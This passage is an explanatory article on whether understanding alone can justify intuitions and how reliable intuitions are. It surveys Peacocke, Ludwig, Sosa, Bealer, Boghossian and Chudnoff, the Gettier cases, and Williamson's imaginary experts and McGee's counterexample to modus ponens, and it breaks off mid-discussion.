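# Can Understanding Alone Justify an Intuition, and How Reliable Are Intuitions?

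## What is an intuition, and what would it mean to base one on understanding alone?

In philosophy, an intuition is a state in which a proposition strikes someone as true without conscious inference, perception, memory or testimony. Philosophers use intuitions to test definitions and moral principles, and logicians and mathematicians rely on them too. Many philosophers hold that an intuition can justify a belief. According to the most popular account, it does so because it comes from understanding the proposition alone.

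In everyday speech, a parent may have an intuition that a child is innocent of a crime, and an experienced nurse may have one that a newborn has sepsis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) sets such cases aside and keeps the term for states like the one most people are in when they consider whether a square could have five sides and it immediately seems that it could not. Another example is the proposition that two different circles can have at most two points in common. Most people who consider it picture a pair of overlapping circles and find the proposition obvious. Egler's *The Problem of Intuitive Presence* (2022) points out that they have pictured only one pair, but the proposition that seems true to them is about every possible pair.

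Someone can understand a proposition without having an intuition about it. For example, when the four corners of a quadrilateral lie on a circle, multiplying the lengths of each pair of opposite sides and adding the two products gives the product of the diagonals. This is a theorem, but most readers who understand every word of it have no sense either way of whether it is true.

According to one of de Morgan's laws, if P or Q, then it is not the case that both not-P and not-Q. For example, if Ann is in Paris or in Rome, then it is not the case that she is both not in Paris and not in Rome. George Bealer (1999) observes in *A Theory of the A Priori* that the law often seems neither true nor false at first, and that after a moment's reflection it suddenly just seems true.

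Chudnoff (2019) argues in *In Search of Intuition* that an intuition can take some reflection to reach. For example, most people have to think briefly before they see that if a is less than 1, then 2 − 2a is greater than 0. Chudnoff counts the result as an intuition because the proposition finally seems true on its own merits rather than because a chain of reasons supports it. He compares this to a treasure hunter who reasons from a map to find the chest, and then simply sees the gold inside. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, by contrast, identifies intuitions with the products of fast, automatic and effortless mental processes, which excludes propositions that become obvious only after some work.

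### Propositions, concepts and understanding

A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and it is either true or false. An English sentence and its French translation express the same proposition. Concepts are the parts of a proposition, such as *dog* and *tail* in the proposition that all dogs have tails. In *Is Intuition Based On Understanding?*, Chudnoff (2012) takes fully understanding a proposition to mean fully grasping its concepts and how they combine. The combination matters because "1 is greater than 2" and "2 is greater than 1" express different propositions with the same concepts.

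This is a modest notion of understanding. A child who hears that matter is energy might grasp *matter*, *energy* and the way the sentence joins them, and still fail in an important sense to understand what the physicist means. But the notion is more demanding than some others, since people often think and talk with concepts they have only partly mastered.

In Chudnoff's formulation, an intuition rests on understanding alone when the psychological process that produces it draws only on the content of the concepts in the intuited proposition and on how they are combined. The process may be conscious or unconscious, and it may involve mental images, analogies or working out logical consequences, but it cannot use any further information about whether the proposition is true. For example, someone who grasps that a vixen is a female fox needs nothing more to see that all vixens are female, but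 would have to observe foxes to find out whether all vixens are cunning.

### Belief, inclination or experience

The simplest account identifies intuitions with beliefs. The philosopher David Lewis called them "simply opinions", and his view is attractive because it adds no new kind of mental state to the ones everybody already accepts. But many beliefs, such as the belief that one is hungry, are plainly not intuitions, so defenders of the account add a condition about where the belief comes from. Some require only that the person did not consciously infer it, which still counts what people believe because they see or remember it as intuition. Kirk Ludwig more strictly requires that the judgement come solely from competence with the concepts involved.

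A visual illusion shows what is wrong with the simple version. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two lines have the same length, but the one with fins that splay outwards at its ends looks longer than the one with arrowheads. It still looks longer to people who have measured both lines and have no doubt that they are equal, so how things look to a person can differ from what that person believes.

Paradoxes have the same effect on intuition. The principle that for any condition there is a set containing exactly the things that meet it seems obvious, but it is false, because the set of all sets that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. Bealer knows this and does not believe the principle, but it still seems true to him when he considers it. Conversely, he believes many theorems whose proofs he has seen, although the theorems themselves seem to him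 neither true nor false.

A second account can handle these cases. Peter van Inwagen suggested that some intuitions are tendencies that make a belief attractive without making us accept it. Someone who knows about the paradox still finds the principle attractive but doesn't accept it. This account needs a restriction too, because people are disposed to believe all sorts of things, for instance that there is a dog nearby, should they turn their heads and see one. Ernest Sosa requires the attraction to come from an ability to tell true from false among propositions the person understands well enough. Any version that defines intuitions only as dispositions still has a problem. A logician driving home in heavy traffic may be disposed to find the principle about sets compelling, but she is having no intuition about sets at that moment.

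On the third account, an intuition is an intellectual seeming, a distinct kind of conscious state that presents a proposition as true without the senses and falls short of belief. Bealer and Chudnoff hold this view. Bengson (2015), in *The Intellectual Given*, supports a version of it with two invented characters. One is a professor so convinced that everything is physical that she no longer feels at all tempted to believe that zombies, creatures physically identical to us but without consciousness, are possible. It still strikes her that they could exist. The other is a scientist who has read decisive evidence against his own theory. The theory no longer strikes him as true, but he is fond of it and still feels inclined to believe it. If both descriptions are coherent, intuitions and felt inclinations to believe can each occur without the other.

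Opponents can reply that the professor does have the inclination and has merely learned to override it. Chudnoff (2011) responds in *What Intuitions Are Like* that if this inclination is unconscious, it cannot be the intuition, which is conscious. If it is conscious, people like Bealer ought to notice it, and they report that they do not. This response depends on how reliable those reports are, and other philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, introspect and find no intellectual seeming beyond an inclination to believe. So the illusion and the paradoxes are strong evidence against the plain belief view, but they do not settle which of the other two views is right. Whatever sort of state an intuition is, we can still ask whether it comes from understanding and whether what it presents is true.

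### Justification, knowledge and defeat

Having justification for a belief means having good grounds, or some other entitlement, to hold it. Justification is weaker than knowledge, because people can have excellent grounds for a false belief but cannot know something false. A priori justification does not depend on sense experience, memory, introspection or testimony, though experience may have been necessary for acquiring the concepts. For example, people have to learn the concept of a vixen, but their justification for believing that all vixens are female can still be a priori.

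A belief can be justified a priori and still be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* gives as a possible example Kant's belief that every event has a cause, which many physicists now reject because they think some subatomic events are genuinely random. Heaps provide another example. A cone-shaped stack of a thousand beans seems to be a heap, and taking one bean away from a heap seems always to leave a heap. But if both claims were true, someone could remove the beans one at a time until none remained and still have a heap. The claims therefore cannot both be true, although a person might be justified in believing each one separately.

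A defeater is a consideration that removes or weakens a justification someone had. Some defeaters count against the proposition itself. For example, a person who finds it obvious that punishing the innocent is always wrong may later imagine a case in which punishing one innocent man is the only way to stop others from punishing him and many other innocent people. Other defeaters only weaken the person's reason for believing the proposition. For example, a mathematician who has worked carefully through a proof may then learn that her proofs of this type usually contain mistakes. She now has less reason to believe the theorem, although what she learned is not evidence that it is false.

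Reliability is a property of a process rather than of a single answer. A student who marks every statement on a list as true will be right about Fermat's Last Theorem if it is on the list, but the method is still unreliable. Chudnoff's test for reliability is safety, which requires that if the process were to produce the intuition that p, p would be true. The test covers both the process's actual record and how it would perform in circumstances that never arise.

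### The Gettier case

The standard example of an intuition overturning a theory comes from Gettier's three-page article *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963). The theory is that a person knows a proposition exactly when it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. Gettier began by assuming that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that if a person is justified in believing one proposition and believes a second because they correctly deduced it from the first, they are justified in believing the second too.

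Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and ten minutes ago Smith counted the coins in Jones's pocket and found ten. Smith therefore has strong evidence that Jones will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket. From this he deduces, and comes to believe, that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he knows neither fact. His belief is true and, by Gettier's second assumption, justified, so the theory implies that he knows the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, but almost any philosopher who reads the story finds that he does not.

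Gettier's second case works the same way. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, a city he picked at random. Jones's car is rented, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

Most later philosophers have taken Gettier's verdict that Smith does not know as a model intuition, though Gettier did not use the word. He called the verdict "equally clear" and gave a reason for it, which is that the coins in Smith's pocket make the belief true, while Smith bases it on a count of the coins in Jones's. A critic could therefore treat the verdict as the conclusion of a short argument. But Gettier's reason persuades only someone to whom it already seems that a belief true by that sort of luck is not knowledge.

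The theory of knowledge that Gettier's cases brought down was fairly young, though textbooks often present his article as the end of an ancient consensus. *Justified True Belief* (Verhaegh 2025) shows that the search for an exact definition of knowledge, and the practice of testing one against intuitions about invented cases, grew out of British debates of the 1940s and 1950s. Many earlier philosophers thought that knowing was not a kind of believing.

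Readers also add details that such stories leave out. In a variant that Egler discusses, Arjun sees a cardboard goldfinch in a tree and believes that a goldfinch is there, while a real one is hidden behind the cardboard. Most people judge that he does not know this. But the story allows that Arjun has learned that every tree with a cardboard bird in it also holds a live one, in which case he presumably would know. The intuition is about the story as readers naturally fill it in, so anyone who attributes the intuition to understanding alone also has to explain how readers fill in the story.

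Suppose that the verdict on Smith is correct. Its justification might come entirely from grasping the concept of knowledge and applying it to the story, or the intuition might contribute something that the concept does not contain. How often such intuitions are right is a different question, and an answer to one need not answer the other. Bealer imagines a creature that guesses the truth of extremely difficult theorems because superior beings secretly plant the guesses by telepathy. The guesses are always right, but they give the creature no reason to believe the theorems. In the heap paradox, by contrast, people who understand perfectly well what a heap is seem to have justification for two claims that cannot both be true.

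Bealer connects the two questions. He argues that intuitions are tied to the truth because of what it is to possess a concept, and he calls the overall reliability of our elementary intuitions about concrete cases one of the most impressive facts about human cognition. This tie holds only for the most part, and in full only for thinkers in very good cognitive conditions, which people come close to when the propositions are simple. Finding out how often actual people get such propositions right requires counting their correct answers.

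## How could understanding a proposition justify believing it?

The idea that understanding is enough goes back to the logical positivists, a group of philosophers of the 1920s and 1930s who thought that all knowledge of the world comes from experience. Mathematics was a problem for them, since nobody establishes 7 + 5 = 12 by experiment. They answered that mathematical statements are true because of what their words mean, so anyone who knows the meanings already has everything needed to know that they are true. Chudnoff quotes the philosopher Paul Benacerraf, who says this was attractive because whatever explains our knowledge of language would also explain our knowledge of mathematics, without needing the special kind of intuition that Kant had relied on.

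Few philosophers still think that meanings make mathematical statements true. Boghossian (2020), in *Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, points out that the proposition that all squares are four-sided is about squares, not the word "square" or the concept *square*, so facts about squares make it true. But he accepts a related claim, that understanding some propositions is enough to justify believing them, and he calls these propositions epistemically analytic. The positivists had hoped to do without intuition, but many of the philosophers who now appeal to understanding do so to explain why we can trust intuition.

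The main alternative is the Platonist view that intuition is a kind of intellectual perception of abstract things, such as numbers and sets. When someone sees a table, light from it reaches their eyes and causes a visual experience. But the number 7 reflects no light and doesn't cause anything, so it is unclear what could connect it to anyone's mind. Boghossian (2016) explains in *Intuitions and the Understanding* that the understanding-based view requires only a connection between a person's thinking and the information in their own concepts. This view also explains why the justification is a priori, because someone who relies on understanding alone is not relying on the senses.

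For this to work, supporters have to show that our concepts contain the relevant information and that we can access it. The main versions of the view differ in their arguments for these two claims.

### Peacocke's rule for "or"

Christopher Peacocke's account of a simple logical law is the most detailed. The law is that, for any A and B, if A, then A or B. For example, if Leo plays the piano, then Leo plays the piano or the violin. According to Peacocke, everyone who fully grasps the concept *or* tacitly represents the rule that "A or B" is true if at least one of its parts is true, and false otherwise. They may never have put the rule into words.

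To see that the law holds, a person supposes that A and B are each true or false, and uses the rule to work out whether "A or B" is true in each case. They also need a rule for *if*. In elementary logic, "if A, then C" is false when A is true and C is false, and true otherwise. Peacocke doesn't spell out this part, but the rule for *if* would belong to the concept *if* in the same way as the rule for *or* belongs to *or*. There are only four cases:

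| A: Leo plays the piano | B: Leo plays the violin | A or B | If A, then A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | true | true |
| false | true | true | true |
| false | false | false | true |

If Leo plays the piano but not the violin, "A or B" is true because A is true, so the whole conditional is true. If he plays neither, A and "A or B" are both false, so the conditional is still true. It is therefore true in every possible case. Some philosophers doubt that *if* works this way in everyday speech, but that makes little difference here, because "A or B" is true whenever A is true.

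Doing this requires no knowledge of Leo. The process uses only what is in the concepts, and a person who applies the rules correctly cannot go wrong, because the rule for *or* determines exactly when a thought containing *or* is true. So Peacocke's example shows that an intuition can come from understanding alone and be reliable. But it is about as favourable a case as there could be, because the rule is short and its four cases are easy to check. Philosophers have spent decades looking for a comparable rule for *know*, and they still disagree about what it is. If readers of Gettier's story are applying such a rule, nobody can say with any confidence what it implies about Smith without relying on the verdict itself.

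### Ludwig's conceptual skill

Ludwig (2007), in *The Epistemology of Thought Experiments*, compares grasping a concept to having a skill. Children usually learn words by using them and finding out which of their mistakes other people treat as mistakes about language, rather than from definitions. They end up able to apply a word correctly without being able to state the conditions for applying it. This would explain why philosophers who understand the word "know" can still struggle to define it. When someone is asked whether Smith knows who will get the job, they apply this skill to a new case.

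Ludwig reserves the word "intuition" for judgements that come solely from this kind of competence. An intuition may have a distinctive feel, but the feel does not justify it. He compares intuition to memory. Someone who remembers locking the door believes it now because they knew it before, but someone who only seems to remember may have exactly the same feeling. Similarly, a judgement can seem to come from competence with a concept when it really comes from a belief about how the world usually works, or from details the person has read into the story.

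Because Ludwig defines intuitions by their origin, he can say that their reliability is guaranteed, but he still has to explain how to tell which apparent intuitions are genuine. He advises trusting the ones that fit with most of the others. This is sensible only if most of them are genuine, and he argues that they must be, because having a concept requires competence in using it, which rules out massive and systematic error. Someone who called most cats dogs and most dogs cats would not have our concept of a dog.

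This argument limits how much error there can be overall, but not where it can occur. A person who is right about thousands of everyday cases of knowledge surely has the concept of knowledge, and would still have it if they were wrong about most of the strange cases philosophers invent. Philosophers most want to rely on intuition in those strange cases.

### Sosa's competence

Ernest Sosa defines an intuition as an attraction to assent that someone feels just from considering a proposition they understand. García-Arnaldos (2026), in *Sobre la defensa de las intuiciones filosóficas*, gives the example that 0 is less than 1. People feel drawn to accept this without basing the attraction on anything like a visual experience. A prejudice that someone has absorbed from their culture can also fit Sosa's definition, so he adds that an attraction justifies a belief only if a competence explains it.

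The seminar handout *A Virtue-Based Account of Intuitions* (2007) sets out what this involves. The proposition must belong to a set of similar propositions, each necessarily true or necessarily false. The person must have a disposition to tell the true ones from the false ones just by understanding them. This disposition must be based in the person, give mostly correct answers in normal conditions, and explain why the person feels attracted to the proposition.

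A thinker whose answers are mostly correct can still get some wrong. Ichikawa (2011) explains in *Virtue, Intuition, and Philosophical Methodology* that Sosa often compares a believer to an archer. A skilled archer can aim well and still miss because of a gust of wind. Likewise, a competent thinker can have a false intuition that still justifies a belief, and Sosa thinks this happens when people accept all the claims that make up the paradox of the heap.

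Sosa doesn't think that every mistake that seems right is justified. Suppose someone reasons that if it rained, the street is wet, and the street is wet, so it rained. This is a fallacy, because a burst pipe could also have wet the street. The pattern of reasoning must have seemed right to the person, but Sosa denies that this gives them justification. He distinguishes faults for which the person is responsible, such as haste and carelessness, from faults that result from the mental make-up that all humans share and that usually serves us well. The fallacy is supposed to come from carelessness, and the mistake about the heap from our shared make-up. But it is hard to be sure which kind of fault is at work, because a fallacy that tempts many people, including careful ones, could also be due to how human minds work.

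One objection to Sosa is that a prejudice can feel exactly like a competent intuition to the person who has it. He replies that perception and memory also have misleading counterparts, and that it is too much to ask for an inner sign that always distinguishes the misleading cases from the genuine ones. Boghossian objects instead that intuitions are supposed to be where justification starts, but on Sosa's account they are themselves justified or unjustified. A visual experience, by contrast, can support a belief without being justified or unjustified itself.

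### Bealer's determinate understanding

Sosa leaves open how many people have the competences he describes. Bealer tries to show that anyone who understands a concept fully enough must have intuitions that are tied to the truth. He starts from the fact that people can think with concepts they have not mastered. In Tyler Burge's example, a man thinks that he has arthritis in his thigh, not realising that arthritis affects only the joints. He has beliefs about arthritis, so he has the concept in a weak sense, but he misunderstands it. Someone who doesn't know whether a contract has to be in writing understands the concept *contract* incompletely. Bealer says that a person who has a concept without any such errors or gaps possesses it determinately.

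He then imagines a woman who coins the word "multigon" in her diary. She applies it to pentagons, octagons and other many-sided figures, but has never considered whether it applies to triangles or rectangles. Suppose she determinately possesses the concept she expresses with it, and that a multigon is either any closed figure with straight sides or only one with five or more. One day she asks herself whether a triangle could be a multigon. She is alert, intelligent and not distracted. Bealer thinks that if multigons are simply closed figures with straight sides, it will seem to her that a triangle could be one, and if they need at least five sides, it will seem to her that it could not. If her intuitions did not match the truth in this way, we should conclude that she had no determinate concept after all, or that she was not thinking normally.

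Bealer turns this into a definition of determinate understanding. It applies to propositions about what a property is, such as the proposition that being a multigon is being a closed figure with straight sides. The definition has two parts:

- **Correctness:** if it is possible for the person to settle that the proposition is true, then it is true.
- **Completeness:** if the proposition is true, then it is possible for the person to settle that it is.

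To settle a question in this sense, a person has to work their intuitions into a theory rather than rely on a single one. The theory's answer has to stay the same however much their intelligence and stock of concepts improve, as long as they keep understanding the proposition in the same way.

The completeness part is too strong. Being water is being H₂O, but chemists had to discover this, and nobody could have settled it by intuition. Bealer therefore requires only that a person who determinately understands the proposition be able to settle that it has some true counterpart, such as a proposition about a similar liquid on another planet, made of that planet's counterparts of hydrogen and oxygen.

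On this account, intuitions are reliable because a person whose intuitions could not lead to the truth would not count as determinately understanding the concepts. But this makes it difficult to tell who understands them determinately. We cannot find out whether the woman with the diary does without some idea of whether her answers about triangles would be right. Chudnoff suspects that determinate understanding is a technical notion that has little to do with what we ordinarily mean by fully grasping a concept. According to *Bealer and the autonomy of philosophy*, even if Bealer is right about what determinate understanding is, it doesn't follow that anyone can answer the central questions of philosophy by reflecting on their intuitions.

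### Constitutive and basis accounts

Understanding might justify a belief in two different ways, and Boghossian complains that philosophers routinely confuse them. On a constitutive account, part of understanding a proposition is being disposed to accept it. His example is that if Mary ate the apple and the pear, then Mary ate the apple. If a child used the word "and" but refused, for no particular reason, to accept this, we would naturally say that the child had not yet learned what "and" means.

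According to Peacocke, to possess the concept *and*, a person must find it primitively compelling to infer A from "A and B", B from "A and B", and "A and B" from A together with B. "Primitively" means that their acceptance of these inferences doesn't rest on some further principle or premise. People can understand *and* without knowing the many other things logicians know about it.

This explains what it takes to have a concept, but not why having it would justify a belief. Being disposed to believe something is not normally a good reason to believe it. A gambler, for example, may be strongly disposed to believe that his luck is about to change. Boghossian therefore needs what he calls a bridge principle, which says that for certain propositions, if being disposed to accept them is part of understanding them, then anyone who understands them is entitled to accept them.

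The constitutive account needs the restriction "for certain propositions". Suppose somebody coins the word "glim" and stipulates that every Monday is a glim and that every glim brings good luck. Anyone who doesn't accept both statements has not learned to use the word as its inventor does, but learning the word cannot justify anyone in believing that Mondays bring good luck. A defender of the account has to explain what makes *and* different from "glim", and Boghossian admits that whether there are any true bridge principles is not a trivial question.

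On a basis account, understanding a proposition gives a person a ground for accepting it, but accepting it is not part of understanding it. One example is the proposition that all quadrilaterals have four interior angles. A quadrilateral is a closed figure made of four line segments linked end to end. This definition doesn't include angles, so someone could understand the definition without ever having wondered how many angles a quadrilateral has. But they can work out the answer, because four segments linked this way meet at four corners, and each corner has one interior angle.

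Boghossian thinks the two accounts cannot both explain the justification for the same belief. If part of understanding a proposition is being disposed to accept it, then using that understanding as a ground would mean treating the disposition as a reason, which it isn't. But the constitutive account may be right about the apple and the pear while the basis account is right about quadrilaterals, and neither account can explain both cases. Timothy Williamson objects to both accounts, arguing that an expert can fully understand a proposition and still reject it.

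It is easy to see how understanding can justify belief when there is a definition to reason from. Gettier's story about Smith is harder to explain, because readers don't deduce from a definition that Smith's belief isn't knowledge. If they have a definition of knowledge in mind at all, it may well be justified true belief, which would make Smith's belief knowledge. It just strikes them that he doesn't know. If their understanding of *know* justifies this verdict, it must do so without giving them a premise to infer it from.

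Sosa can say that their understanding gives them a reliable competence to judge such cases. Boghossian doesn't think reliability justifies beliefs, so he proposes instead that understanding produces an intellectual seeming, which supports the belief in roughly the way a visual experience supports a belief about what is in front of us. He now also thinks that some seemings justify beliefs without coming from understanding alone.

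### Chudnoff's five assumptions

Chudnoff is sceptical of the understanding-based view. In order to test it without tying it to any one philosopher's theory, he works with five assumptions about what its supporters are committed to:

1. Understanding a proposition consists in fully grasping its concepts and how they combine.
2. Someone who fully grasps a concept thereby has some information, which is the content of the concept.
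3. An intuition is based on understanding if the psychological process behind it draws only on this content and on how the concepts combine.
4. This process reliably generates true intuitions.
5. A properly developed version of the view will account for all the justification that intuitions provide.

The assumption about information requires less than it seems to. Philosophers disagree about how much a person has to know to grasp the concept *dog*. Jerry Fodor thought someone could have it without even knowing that dogs are animals, whereas others think it involves having a small theory about dogs. Chudnoff allows for both views, and for Ludwig's view that grasping a concept is a skill. Skills aren't true or false the way information is, but we can describe the skill of using "or" by writing down the rule it follows. Chudnoff counts a person who has the skill as having the information in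 that rule.

Sosa and Bealer might say that they have no theory of the psychological process, since what matters to them is that it leads to the truth. Chudnoff replies that they are still committed to some process that leads from understanding to intuition without using anything else. It would be strange to say that an intuition came from understanding alone but deny that there is such a process.

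He derives a claim he calls The Conditional from the five assumptions. It states that if someone's intuition that p justifies them in believing p, then the intuition results from a reliable psychological process that draws only on the content of the concepts in p and on how they combine. If the view accounts for all intuitive justification, any intuition that justifies a belief must be based on understanding. It must therefore come from a process that draws only on the concepts and their combination, and supporters of the view hold that this process is reliable.

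The Conditional makes the view much easier to test, because a single counterexample would refute it. A critic has to find an intuition that justifies a belief but could not have come from a process that is both reliable and limited to the concepts. Chudnoff thinks that the Jordan curve theorem is such a case. Showing that the process meets only one of these conditions would not save The Conditional, because a reliable process might use information that is not in the concepts, and a process that uses only the concepts might be unreliable.

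Supporters can avoid the challenge by no longer claiming that their view covers all intuitive justification. They could apply it only to intuitions about *or*, *and* and quadrilaterals, and say that other intuitions justify beliefs in some other way. They would then need a second theory for those other intuitions, and if it also worked for the simple ones, it would be unclear why they needed the first.

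### Why the process has to be reliable

Most supporters of the view agree that an unreliable process cannot produce intuitions that justify, but they disagree about why. Suppose someone sees, by Peacocke's method, that if A, then A or B. Reliabilists such as Sosa think she is justified because she is using a competence that gets such things right. Ludwig also thinks the process has to be reliable, but he thinks her justification comes from her competence with the concept *or*, and that this competence makes the process reliable.

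Other philosophers, including Chudnoff, think that her belief is justified by how the law seems to her when she considers it. On their view, an unreliable process could still give her justification. But it could not give her knowledge, because it is hard to see how someone could know something through a process that usually gets such things wrong. So someone could reject the understanding-based view of justification and still hold a similar view of how intuitions produce knowledge, which would also need the reliability condition.

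Bealer imagines a creature that guesses difficult theorems by telepathy. Its guesses are always right but give it no reason to believe anything, which is a problem for the simplest reliabilist view. Sosa can handle this case because he requires the person to be able to tell true from false by understanding alone, and the creature cannot. Bealer instead thinks that a basic source of evidence must be necessarily linked to the truth, not just linked because of how things happen to work.

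Bealer requires only our most basic sources of evidence to be reliable, and he takes these to be experience and intuition. Other sources can provide evidence even if they are unreliable. For example, someone surrounded by skilful liars still gets evidence from what the liars say, as long as the person can't detect the lies.

Philosophers who deny that reliability is what justifies a belief still have reason to care about it. Boghossian rejects reliabilism but accepts that evidence of a source's unreliability can undermine the justification it seemed to give. If people found out that their intuitions about some subject were usually wrong, this would undermine their justification for beliefs based on those intuitions, whichever theory of justification is correct.

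Chudnoff tests reliability by safety, that is, by whether the intuitions a process would produce would be true. Another possible test is whether the person would stop believing p if p were false. This works well for beliefs about the weather, but Ichikawa quotes Sosa's objection that the test is hard to make sense of for the belief that 1 + 1 = 2, because we would have to ask what people would believe if 1 + 1 were not 2.

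Safety doesn't raise this problem, but a belief in a single mathematical truth passes the safety test very easily. Fermat's Last Theorem could not have been false, so even the student who marks every statement as true passes on that theorem. The test is useful only if we also consider what other intuitions the same process would produce, and to do that we have to know which process it is.

### Which process are we assessing?

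When a person understands a proposition and then has an intuition about it, the events in their mind are an example of many types of process. A woman who sees that if A, then A or B is thinking, thinking about logic, and, more specifically, working out when an "or" thought is true. She is also somehow coming to accept that if A, then A or B. Thinking in general produces many errors, and thinking about logic produces some. Coming to accept this particular law, however it happens, never produces an error, because the law is true. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among such descriptions the generality problem.

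Chudnoff suggests that the process must be one that psychologists could recognise as a natural kind and use to explain why people have the intuitions they do. This rules out the process of somehow coming to believe a given theorem, which is perfectly reliable but explains nothing. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman have argued that this sort of restriction still leaves more than one process to choose from. Chudnoff thinks this does not matter for his purposes, because his complaint against the understanding-based view is that in some cases it is hard to find even one suitable process that is reliable.

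The generality problem is more serious for Sosa. In his theory, a competence is a disposition to tell true from false among a set of similar propositions, so he needs to say which set. Most adults can tell at once that 7 + 5 = 12. They have an excellent competence if the set contains only sums of small numbers, but a very poor one if it contains all of arithmetic, including products of ten-digit numbers, which they can't judge without working them out. Whether their intuition about 7 + 5 justifies a belief should not depend on which set we choose. *A Virtue-Based Account of Intuitions* lists this as an objection to Sosa but gives no reply, only a bracketed note about a "failed attempt at a solution".

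Ichikawa finds a similar difficulty in the step from having an intuition to believing it. Sosa says that a belief cannot be justified if it rests on an intuition that did not come from a competence. But a careful woman might reject her intuitions when she is tired or suspects that she is biased, and still believe one bad intuition because nothing about it seemed suspicious. Her habit of believing only intuitions that pass these checks may well be reliable enough to count as a competence. If it is, her belief would seem to be justified even though the intuition was not.

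The paradox of the heap shows how much can depend on the choice. It seems true that taking one bean from a heap always leaves a heap. Sosa thinks people are justified in believing this before they notice the paradox, because the intuition comes from a competence that usually produces correct intuitions. That is plausible if the competence is for applying ordinary concepts such as *heap* and *bald*. But the relevant set might instead contain only claims that one tiny change can never make a difference, such as the claim that losing one hair never makes anyone bald. These claims all lead to paradoxes in the same way, and if they are false, as is usually thought, people's intuitions about them are nearly always wrong.

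## Can someone fully understand a claim and still reject it?

In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Timothy Williamson argues that an expert could fully understand any claim and still reject it. If so, understanding a claim never guarantees that someone will accept it, which makes it harder to see how understanding alone could justify accepting it. He and Boghossian dispute the argument through much of their joint book, *Debating the A Priori* (2020).

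One of Williamson's examples is the claim that whoever knows something believes it. Many philosophers have denied this, although it looks like something that anyone who understands "know" and "believe" would have to accept. For instance, a quiz contestant may give the right date for a battle she learned about at school while thinking she is only guessing. Some people would say that she knows the date but doesn't believe it. They may be mistaken, but in a passage that Boghossian quotes, Williamson says that nobody could plausibly accuse philosophers who deny the claim of failing to understand the words.

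### Williamson's imaginary experts

Many philosophers have thought that anyone who rejects certain claims must misunderstand them. H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson imagined a man who says that his neighbour's three-year-old understands a difficult theory in logic. We would not believe him, but the child could change our minds by explaining the theory. Grice and Strawson thought that if the man instead said the three-year-old was an adult, and meant it literally, we should conclude that he did not know what one of his words meant.

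Williamson disagrees. Wikforss's *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?* (2009) quotes his suggestion that the man could explain away the evidence with wild theories, for example that polluted water slows people's development in that area. The man would be foolish, but he could still mean what everyone else means by "adult".

Williamson thinks that people could reject even "Every vixen is a vixen" without misunderstanding it, and he invents two characters who do. One of them, Peter, believes that "Every F is a G" implies that there is at least one F. He also believes a theory he found on the internet that there are no foxes. He therefore doubts that every vixen is a vixen, because he thinks this would imply that vixens exist.

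Stephen has an unusual theory about vague words. He thinks some animals, perhaps distant ancestors of today's foxes, are borderline cases, so it is neither true nor false that they are vixens. According to his theory, it is then also neither true nor false that if such an animal is a vixen, it is a vixen. So he doesn't accept that every vixen is a vixen.

*Is anything knowable on the basis of understanding alone?* (2011), a seminar handout on Williamson's argument, points out that if Peter and Stephen misunderstand any word, it must be "every". But we can suppose that both have published articles on the logic of "every" and insist that they use it with its ordinary English meaning. Having a false theory about a word's meaning doesn't change what a person means by it. If someone thinks that young male foxes count as vixens, we would naturally say he believes that some vixens are male, which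 would be wrong if he meant something else by "vixen".

Williamson's explanation is that understanding a word depends on how a person uses it overall. Peter makes up for being unorthodox about one sentence by being orthodox about many others, so no single sentence can test whether he understands. Williamson's later paper *Accepting a Logic, Accepting a Theory* treats accepting a new logic as a special case of accepting a new scientific theory. If that is right, we should expect some experts to reject logical principles that seem obvious, just as physicists have rejected principles about motion that seem obvious.

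### McGee's counterexample to modus ponens

Peter and Stephen are fictional, but Vann McGee, a distinguished logician, really has rejected modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer B from "if A, then B" and A. Many philosophers regard this rule as part of understanding the word "if". In 1985 McGee published several purported counterexamples to it.

The best known is about the American presidential election of 1980. Just before the vote, polls showed the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter. John Anderson, the other Republican in the race, was a distant third. People who knew this had good reason to believe two things:

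1. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan does not win, Anderson will.
2. A Republican will win.

By modus ponens, it follows that if Reagan does not win, Anderson will. But people who had seen the polls had no reason to believe this, because Carter was far ahead of Anderson and would almost certainly win if Reagan did not.

An argument can look bad only because small doubts about its premises add up. Someone who is 90% sure of each of two premises may be only about 80% sure that both are true. Williamson notes that this isn't happening here, because people who had seen the polls were confident that both premises were true together.

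Most philosophers still think modus ponens is valid and that something is wrong with McGee's example. Williamson goes along with the majority, but his argument works either way. If McGee is right, people who understand "if" perfectly well can correctly reject some instances of modus ponens. If he is wrong, he is an expert on "if" who rejects a valid rule, and it would be absurd to tell him he needs to learn what the word means.

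However, the example doesn't show that someone could reject every instance of the rule. Its first premise has one conditional inside another, and McGee's other cases are similar. They give no reason to doubt the inference from "If it is raining, the street is wet" and "It is raining" to "The street is wet." A defender of the view could say that understanding "if" only requires accepting simple instances like this one.

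Williamson's argument requires that someone could understand even the simplest inferences, such as the one from "A and B" to A, and still reject them. A theory of vague words could lead someone to do this. Suppose a logician holds that a conjunction is borderline if any part of it is borderline, and that we may accept anything that isn't false. Leo cannot play the piano, and he is borderline tall. On her theory, "Leo plays the piano and Leo is tall" is borderline, so we may accept it. But "Leo plays the piano" is false, so the inference leads from an acceptable claim to a false one. Her theory is strange, but in everyday life she may use "and" just as everyone else does.

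### Could the expert still find the inference compelling?

This logician threatens the constitutive account, which holds that part of understanding "and" is being disposed to infer A from "A and B". In *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, Boghossian (2020) calls such an expert Vanna and supposes that she thinks the inference fails in some remote subject such as quantum mechanics.

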